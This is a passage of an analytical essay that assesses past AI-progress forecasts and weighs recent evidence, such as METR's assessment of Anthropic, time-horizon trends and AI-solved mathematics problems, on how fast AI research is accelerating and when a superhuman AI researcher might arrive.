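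The 2016 predictions also look less accurate now. The researchers' median date for AI proving theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals was 2066, and AI was doing so by 2026. Alexander's good score for the predictions didn't reflect this forty-year error because he could grade only what had happened or come due by 2023.

### The 2022 tournament and the 2025 survey

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters made predictions about AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and the climate. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how likely each group had thought the results that AI later achieved were.

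| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Language models improved faster than expected, which raised all four scores, so the table is better evidence of one big mistake than of four separate ones. The superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four outcomes happening, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500, only if the outcomes had been independent.

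The forecasters were too optimistic about at least one new technology, green hydrogen. Superforecasters had expected it to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple formula that continued the existing trend.

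Forecasts for 2025 were much more accurate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted where several measures would stand at the end of that year.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics with checkable answers) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
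| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Part of the difference between the two exercises comes from the length of the forecast. If something quadruples every year and forecasters expect it to double, their figure will be half the true one after one year and an eighth after three. The 2022 forecasters also made their predictions before ChatGPT was released, while those in the later survey had seen two years of rapid progress.

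Some respondents made their forecasts after part of the progress they were predicting had already happened. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, and that OpenAI announced its o3 model during that period. The model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so anyone who answered in January had much less left to predict.

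The respondents were also unusual. Most came through the newsletter and X posts of the AI Digest, a site about AI progress, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Enthusiasts' forecasts do well when progress is fast, so it would take a slow year to show whether these respondents judged the technology correctly or just tend to give high numbers.

Even these forecasters predicted only a little over half of the revenue. Many assumed it would double or triple, but it grew nearly fivefold. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found a similar mixture in an earlier contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, where people underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of publications. So forecasters have fairly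 consistently underestimated AI's test scores, but they have overestimated some other things about AI.

### Todd's comparison

The broadest recent assessment of AI predictions is Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, looked back over the 18 months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had done better but had still underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group to have overestimated it, and he thinks only slightly.

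| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
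| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were higher than most, so the typical forecaster missed by more than the table shows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a median expert forecast of 55% on FrontierMath by 2027 and 75% by 2030, and models passed both scores in 2026.

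Todd blames some of his errors on misreading the scores. On a hard test, a rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, just like a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects another two-point gain will soon guess far too low, because four more doublings would take 4% to 64%. Todd was also unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often predicted a figure halfway between the fast trend and the old one, but the fast trend continued.

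#### How well the conclusion holds up

The figures are convincing, but "almost everyone" is too strong, because at least one sizeable group expected the progress. The 421 people in the earlier survey predicted the FrontierMath score for the end of 2025 almost exactly. Todd made his forecast in August 2025, well after they made theirs, and expected a lower score for a date a year later.

Eighteen months is also a short time, and AI progress sped up during it, so anyone who habitually predicts rapid progress would have done well. The measures tend to rise together, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of unrelated forecasts would. Most of them are benchmarks. Where Todd looked at the wider economy, he found that forecasters had been right to expect little effect on GDP or employment so far.

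Todd is not a neutral judge either. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and people accused him of believing company hype, so a finding that the hype was nearly right suits him. But he publishes his own wrong predictions, including some embarrassing ones, and acknowledges that his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

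His verdict on the company leaders is his least certain. His rule of thumb is that what they predicted would happen in six months took six to 18. If it took 18, they were more than slightly optimistic. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five well-known AI predictions and judged four of them wrong, including Musk's date for AI smarter than any human and Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The correct one came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who had bet against Paul Christiano that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

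Five predictions are too few to give a success rate, and the site deliberately picks attention-grabbing ones. Its grading can also be harsh. It marks Geoffrey Hinton wrong for saying in 2016 that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, because the number of American radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That increase shows he was wrong to say hospitals should stop training radiologists, but it doesn't measure how well the software reads scans.

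### The missed mathematics forecast

Todd's most striking example is mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the researchers' median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054.

In mid-May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart (The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026)). On September 8 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations that describe how fluids flow. As many as 10,000 AI agents had worked on it together, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems, and in November it solved the Riemann hypothesis. The researchers had expected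 to wait nearly thirty years, but they waited 21 months.

Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He hadn't expected FrontierMath scores to rise so fast, and he thought there might be a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and finding something new.

Other forecasters did better than the survey median, though the questions varied.

| Who | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
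| Experts on the LEAP panel, August–September 2025 | AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium problem | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Dan Mayland, a superforecaster | The same | 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030, 80% by 2040 |
| 17 people on Metaculus | AI solves one alone, in a peer-reviewed journal | Median December 2035 |
| A small prediction market, July 2025 | AI solves one | 55% for 2025–2029 |

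The first row comes from LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the third from Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), and the last from Mantic's *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*. The LEAP experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving a chance of 81% or more by 2040 and another quarter giving 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

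Mayland explains his 2% forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, waits at least two years after publication before it recognises a solution. A proof would have had to appear by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027. So although OpenAI's solution came far earlier than nearly everyone expected, Mayland's 2% will probably score very well. Some of the panel's other low forecasts may also reflect this rule rather than doubts about AI, so the survey median of 2054 is the clearer error.

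A remark by Demis Hassabis influenced Mayland most. Hassabis had said at the start of 2025 that DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Mayland had to decide whether this was a serious estimate or a boast, and was surprised that other forecasters seemed to give it so little weight. Hassabis turned out to be nearly right about the timing, although it was a rival company that solved one, about two months later than he had suggested. This is the best example of an insider knowing something useful that most outsiders had ignored. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, also predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon make this kind of progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

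### Amodei's forecast about code

Dario Amodei has made a forecast precise enough to check. In March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months (Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026)). That put the deadline between June and September 2025.

He didn't say whose code he meant. An audience at a foreign-policy think tank would naturally have assumed he meant code in general, including the software of banks, hospitals and governments. On that reading he was wrong, and AI Forecast Ledger grades the prediction as missed.

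On the other reading, Amodei meant code at Anthropic. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) complains that the forecast "quietly became 'at Anthropic'" once the deadline had passed. This version is much closer to the truth, since Amodei reported in January 2026 that some of the strongest engineers he knew were handing almost all their coding to AI. But outsiders can't check what share of Anthropic's code AI writes or when it reached 90%. The share also depends on how the company counts. If a model drafts a hundred lines and an engineer rewrites thirty of them, the AI's share could be counted as 70% or 100%.

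The broad reading is fairer, because a forecaster shouldn't get to narrow a claim after seeing the result. But the narrow reading suggests how Amodei went wrong. He could see what was happening in his own company, where people build the tools and are eager to use them, and he seems to have assumed that everyone else was a few months behind. Other insiders could easily make the same mistake, so their forecasts may be good guides to what their own laboratories will do but poor guides to what everyone else will.

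Even if AI had written 90% of code, as forecast, that would not have meant it was doing 90% of a programmer's job. If coding takes up 40% of a programmer's week and AI writes 90% of the code instantly, with no checking needed, the programmer becomes only about 1.6 times as productive.

Amodei's record on AGI is harder to score. A commenter on Todd's March 2025 article, *The case for AGI by 2030*, recalled Amodei telling Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that something much like AGI was two or three years away. If that is a fair summary, that period ended in 2026, when Amodei still expected powerful AI in another year or two.

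### From benchmarks to superintelligence

The people who forecast benchmarks best don't agree about when superintelligence will arrive. In the 2025 survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later had nearly the same accuracy in forecasting benchmarks. Epoch AI points out that two people can expect identical test scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, for example, disagree about dates largely because they disagree about how closely benchmarks track progress towards HLMI. In the 2022 tournament, too, accuracy on the short-range questions had no clear relationship with people's views about long-term risks.

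Even RE-Bench, which was designed to measure skill at AI research, has tasks with clear feedback, while a real project may involve millions of lines of code and several jobs at once. A model can therefore beat the human expert's score, as one did in 2025, without being able to run a research programme.

Forecasters have also been bad at predicting the order in which AI would master tasks. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order researchers expected in 2022 and the actual order. They expected AI to master *Angry Birds* first, but it still hadn't in 2023, when ChatGPT was already writing essays. The 2023 survey's forecast for machines that could do every human task was 2047, yet a year later researchers forecast a major mathematical proof by AI for 2054. They apparently thought such a proof would be one of the last things AI achieved, but it came while models still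 struggled with ordinary office work.

A task that looks decades away may be nearly solved, so a confident claim that superintelligence can't arrive before 2040 deserves suspicion. But solving the Navier–Stokes problem 28 years early doesn't mean every other ability will also come 28 years early. A superintelligence has to be far better than people at practically everything, so its arrival date depends on the last important ability AI achieves, and nobody has shown that they can tell which one that will be.

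The same caution applies to the median forecast of 2050 for AGI that LEAP's experts gave in spring 2026. In the same survey, they predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that a model with a score of 3 hours and 6 minutes appeared before the survey had closed. Since the experts were that far behind on a measure they could look up, their AGI forecast may well be too late too. But nobody can tell from this whether it is too late by three years or twenty, because the panel's definition of AGI covers far more than software tasks.

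A more direct test comes in 2030. The 2022 tournament asked whether Nick Bostrom would say by then that AGI exists. The experts put the chance at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%, lower than the chance the superforecasters gave AI of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

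## What does the outside evidence show?

Outside evidence now supports the insiders on one important point, that AI is speeding up AI research. In the best measurement, METR, a group that tests AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Predicting a date for superintelligence from this is much harder, because the shortest forecasts assume that the speed-up will keep growing, and outsiders have measured it only once, at one company.

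### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff studied Anthropic from the inside for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and published the results on November 5 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, but they did not try the unreleased models.

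*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. METR is not fully independent of Anthropic. One member of the team turned down a job offer that the company made during talks, and METR admits that it could lose future access if it criticises a company.

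METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's team was not unanimous, and METR would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade, so the estimate doesn't cover the open-ended work that doubters care about most.

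#### The index behind the figure

METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI designed the index because models soon get nearly full marks on any single test, after which the test can't show further progress. The index combines many tests of different difficulty. If C is a model's capability, D is a test's difficulty and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones, then

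expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Analysts fit C, D and a to all the known scores at once. They can then compare models given different tests on one scale, much as chess ratings compare players who have never played each other.

Index points have no natural meaning, so "twice as fast" means only that the line on the chart is twice as steep. But the forum user dprkay (2026) points out in *dprkay's Shortform* that a straight line on the index corresponds to exponential growth in the length of task that models can do. If task length had been doubling every eight months, for example, a line twice as steep would mean doubling every four months.

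| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same data | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

At an estimated 1.9 times its earlier rate, Anthropic made almost as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the 95% interval makes this look more certain than it is, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the uncertainty from choosing which models to include and from assuming how difficulty varies between tasks. Changing the assumption about difficulty gives estimates from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

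METR offers two explanations for why the figure for all developers is lower, at 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or other companies may tune their models to the tests more than Anthropic does, which would make 1.4 the less reliable number. The 1.9 figure describes Anthropic alone, so an outsider's estimate of how fast the whole field is moving should probably start below that.

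#### A jump or a faster pace?

Judging by Anthropic's public models alone, progress may have jumped once, in spring 2026, when the company introduced its larger Mythos model, and kept its old pace before and after. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that such a jump might be temporary if Mythos used more computing power than the trend would predict.

The unreleased models make a one-off jump harder to believe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, whereas a one-off jump should have looked less like a trend as more models were added. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

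But dprkay tried several other lines through the same points and found that one with a jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fitted quite well. That would still be an acceleration, but any forecast that starts from a doubled rate would be somewhat too early.

#### How much of it is due to AI?

METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. It thinks other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said the biggest of these was probably hiring. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more with AI's help. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

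METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers reported "signs of life". Nobody at METR described an AI that improves itself without people.

#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment, and METR writes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of the bottlenecks that might slow research. Anthropic said it was protecting details that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check.

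Outsiders can examine the index scores, as dprkay did, but they have to take the 80% on trust. METR saw the redacted evidence and drew its conclusions partly from it, so the redactions don't show that the evidence was weak. But METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't judge whether METR picked the right one. The most important redacted details are probably those about the bottlenecks. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw nothing that would prevent research from accelerating further, and people with long timelines would most like to check that claim.

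### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that a doubling implies AI is making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the removed evidence.

The calculation starts from effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates (on a logarithmic scale) add. Suppose that algorithms normally supply a share s of progress and computing power supplies the rest. If computing power goes on growing at its old rate and total progress becomes A times as fast, algorithms must improve k times as fast, where

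k = 1 + (A − 1)/s

With A = 2, k is 3 if algorithms account for half of normal progress and 2.5 if they account for two thirds. Cotra first estimates the same range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the acceleration may be less than double and AI may not have caused all of it.

The next step is from algorithms to labour. Researchers need computing power to test ideas as well as time to think of them. Cotra uses a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in economics, and gives the two inputs equal weight, so that

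rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If the computing power doesn't speed up, doubling the rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

Finally, Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 because ideas get harder to find, but calls the figure very uncertain. A laboratory that moves twice as fast uses up its easy improvements twice as fast, while its human staff grows no faster than before, so AI has to give researchers more and more help just to sustain the new pace.

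"Ten times the labour" here means that each researcher does ten days' work every day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, since large teams have to coordinate and many tasks must be done in order.

#### How much the assumptions matter

The answer depends heavily on METR's estimate of the overall speed-up. The table assumes that algorithms account for half of normal progress and leaves out the final allowance for harder ideas.

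| Overall progress | Algorithmic progress | Researchers' labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

So the range that would not have surprised METR, from 1.3 to 3, becomes under 3 to 25 for labour. The equal weights matter just as much. Tripling algorithmic progress would take about 5 times the labour if labour had a weight of 0.7 and computing power 0.3, and about 39 times if the weights were reversed.

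Cotra also assumes that AI helps only by saving researchers' time. But if AI also makes experiments more efficient, or picks better ones, a company gets more out of the same chips, and Anthropic could have doubled its pace with much less than a tenfold gain in labour. Cotra seems right that doubling the pace takes more than twice the labour, because labour is only one input to research, but the figure of ten is much less certain.

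#### What staff report

Anthropic's staff gave a similar number in October, when they estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra remarks on how well the two figures agree, but this is weak confirmation, since her method could also have produced 3 or 25. The staff voted with emoji in informal Slack polls, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

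People have misjudged how much AI speeds up their work before. In an early-2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer to do tasks when they could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%, according to a February update by METR (2026). Afterwards, the programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster. METR believes AI probably does speed programmers up now, but its later trial gave only very weak evidence of how much, partly because of changes in who was willing to take part.

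In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Speed overstates the gain because people use AI for work they would otherwise not have bothered to do.

Anthropic's count of code has the same problem. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the real productivity gain. METR's Thomas Kwa calculated that it still implied researchers were more than twice as productive, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Kwa (2026) notes that colleagues at METR disagree.

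An earlier claim from the spring, that the Mythos model made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, also met with disbelief. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it "very unlikely" that the model was as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast. By October staff were reporting three times that figure. The models may have improved enormously over the summer, or the answers may reflect enthusiasm more than output. METR's finding of doubled progress makes the first explanation more plausible than it was in spring, but both could be partly true.

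Controlled experiments would help to settle this. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave people eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. Those randomly assigned Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. That speedup is in addition to any that Opus 4.6 already provided. The pilot is better evidence than a poll, but it covers only one task, with an easily measured result.

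### The threshold in Anthropic's stock-market filing

Anthropic disclosed in the filing for its stock-market launch in November that it "may imminently meet" a threshold it calls dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. The threshold comes from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, it has two parts:

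- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research.
- The acceleration is plausibly the result of AI automating research, and not of faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's central estimates are consistent with that, but they don't settle the question. METR measured well-specified tasks, while the threshold concerns overall progress, and the historical rate METR used for comparison may not be the fastest sustained rate. A true figure of 1.8 would also be below the threshold.

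In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI's help was significant but had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

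A company can face lawsuits if it misleads investors in a filing like this, so it has more reason to be careful there than its chief executive does on a podcast. But the same rules give it a reason to list every risk it can think of, and saying that something "may" happen commits it to very little. The threshold is also far below superintelligence, since Anthropic could meet it while people still chose every research project.

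### The AI Futures Project's return to 2027

The AI Futures Project's forecasts depend on the speed of AI research as directly as any other group's, and they have changed direction twice.

| When | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The *AI 2027* scenario has superintelligence by the end of 2027; Kokotajlo's median for AGI is 2028 |
| January 2026 | Newspapers report 2034 as the new model's date for superintelligence; Kokotajlo has been saying "around 2030" for AGI |
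| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters who wrote the update expect SAR to arrive in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

The rows cover different events, so they don't form a consistent series. The last change is still striking, because the forecasters made it in less than three months and call METR's assessment the biggest single reason.

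METR estimates that the pace of progress has about doubled and that about 80% of the acceleration is due to AI. From these estimates, Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.74). Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, the chance of a figure that high by November was less than 4%.

#### Why the methods give different dates

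| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Start from the model's simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each index point adds to the speed-up | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's own graph of how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
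| Extend staff's reported speed-up exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The February date is the earliest mainly because that method includes recursive self-improvement. In the typical simulation that passes the test, AI's judgment about experiments had also reached the level of a median researcher by September 2026. The date moves later if the simulations must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, because AI's contribution grows more slowly in those simulations than in most of the ones that match November alone.

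A weakness of this method is that it keeps only the simulations that agree with METR, which were rare to begin with. Their rarity is a reason to suspect that the model is wrong, in which case even the simulations that agree with METR may be wrong about what happens next. Lifland and colleagues looked for such an error but could not reach a strong conclusion.

The straight-line methods leave out recursive self-improvement, so the dates they give could be too late. They also assume that a fast year will be followed by a similar one. The method based on staff reports uses the figures most likely to be exaggerated, but it gives the latest date because it assumes that the speed-up grows at a steady exponential rate. Its authors think the speed-up may grow faster than that.

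Lifland and colleagues also cite a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which superintelligence arrives in about a year. That result holds only if better software can sustain an intelligence explosion without more chips, which people with long timelines deny.

Five of these six calculations point to 2027, but they are much less independent than they look, because nearly all of them rely on Anthropic's data from the past year or so, on METR's reading of those data, or on both. If hiring caused more of the acceleration than METR thinks, most of the estimates would move later together. They also estimate when SAR will arrive, and the group is much less sure about what follows. It puts the chance of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 at 35–65%, so there could well be a superhuman AI researcher by then that still can't match the best lawyers or doctors.

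#### How the scenario has compared with events

In November 2025 Kokotajlo said that things were going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. A year later, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario. This hardly vindicates the scenario, since their own model had not predicted it and the most dramatic events all lie in 2027. But the scenario's focus on the automation of AI research, which many experts then treated as remote, has held up well.

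The scenario has been less accurate about the length of tasks that AI can do, at least outside tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared it with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The tasks that AI could do with 80% reliability in the scenario were more than a hundred times longer than those it managed at that reliability in real work at either company.

### How long a task can AI do?

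METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. It has been doubling about every four months. In April 2026 the time horizon at 80% reliability was about three hours. If the doubling continued, it would reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, in mid-2029, after a little over nine doublings.

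Errors in today's time horizon would hardly change that date. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that plausible errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If the horizon doubles every four months, that shifts the date by less than five months. The doubling time affects the date far more, but it changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

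It is less clear whether each doubling represents the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models were past that easy stretch by 2025, so it can't explain the growth since then. But it is a reason not to assume that going from a week to a year will be as easy as going from an hour to a day.

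On November 20, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but the models did much worse when a task called for judgment. When asked to design new tests of AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing good tests is part of AI research, so the models' failure to do it is some of the best evidence that SAR has not arrived.

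#### Real work at OpenAI

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, the company reported that agents working without human help finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they passed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks to do with running models. Both announcements can be true, because a system that can do a task lasting a few days may not do it reliably.

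Naam thinks this kind of evidence undermines the short forecasts. Extending METR's chart with the capabilities index gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability for the best models of September 2026. Naam's estimate from OpenAI's real work is 133 times shorter, or about 12 minutes. When Naam compares the same models in both settings, the horizon for real work is still 33 times shorter.

The 80% figure is a harsh measure of messy work, though. Some real tasks fail because the request is unclear or a file is missing, however capable the agent is. If 15% of tasks are impossible for such reasons, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Something like this may be happening in OpenAI's own data. Success falls only from 80% to 46% as tasks get fifteen times longer, from 12 minutes to about three hours, so length can't be the main reason for failure.

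Even a factor of 133 is only about seven doublings, so if horizons in real work doubled every four months, they would reach any given length a little over two years after the horizons on tests. Naam's more important finding is that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly than that between June and October. If this continues, the gap will keep widening, and a date taken from METR's chart could be too early by far more than two years. Four months of data from one company aren't enough to tell whether it will continue, and Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, hasn't published comparable figures.

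### Mathematics and the economy

The mathematics of autumn 2026 is the strongest public evidence of what AI can do at its best. After the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis came several more famous results within two weeks. On November 23 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the 1970s, as Scott Aaronson (2026) described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. A day later OpenAI released AI solutions to two long-standing problems in optimisation, which Sophie Huiberts (2026) explained in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*

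One of the optimisation results, a new algorithm for linear programming (finding the best plan under a set of limits), is closer to AI research than a typical proof is, because AI companies need better algorithms from their researchers. But people had posed the question decades earlier and agreed on what would count as an answer, so the result is limited as evidence about AI research in the same way as the Riemann proof that impressed Wang.

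AI's effects on the economy are still small. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Jason Furman, 2026) estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. This increase comes from spending on AI, not from anything AI has produced. Furman called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

Software should be among the first industries to benefit from AI. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Anthropic's eightfold increase in code may therefore not mean a similar increase in finished software.

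### What would two years look like, and twenty?

The same evidence can fit very different arrival dates, so it helps to ask what each kind of evidence would look like if superintelligence were two years away and if it were twenty.

| Evidence | If it were two years away | If it were twenty years away |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress at the leading companies | The speed-up keeps growing through 2027, well past double | It settles near double, or shrinks as the easy improvements run out |
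| AI in open-ended research | AI soon starts to choose good questions and design useful tests | AI still needs people to do this after several more generations of models |
| Task length in real work | It grows about as fast as on tests, or catches up | It keeps falling further behind |
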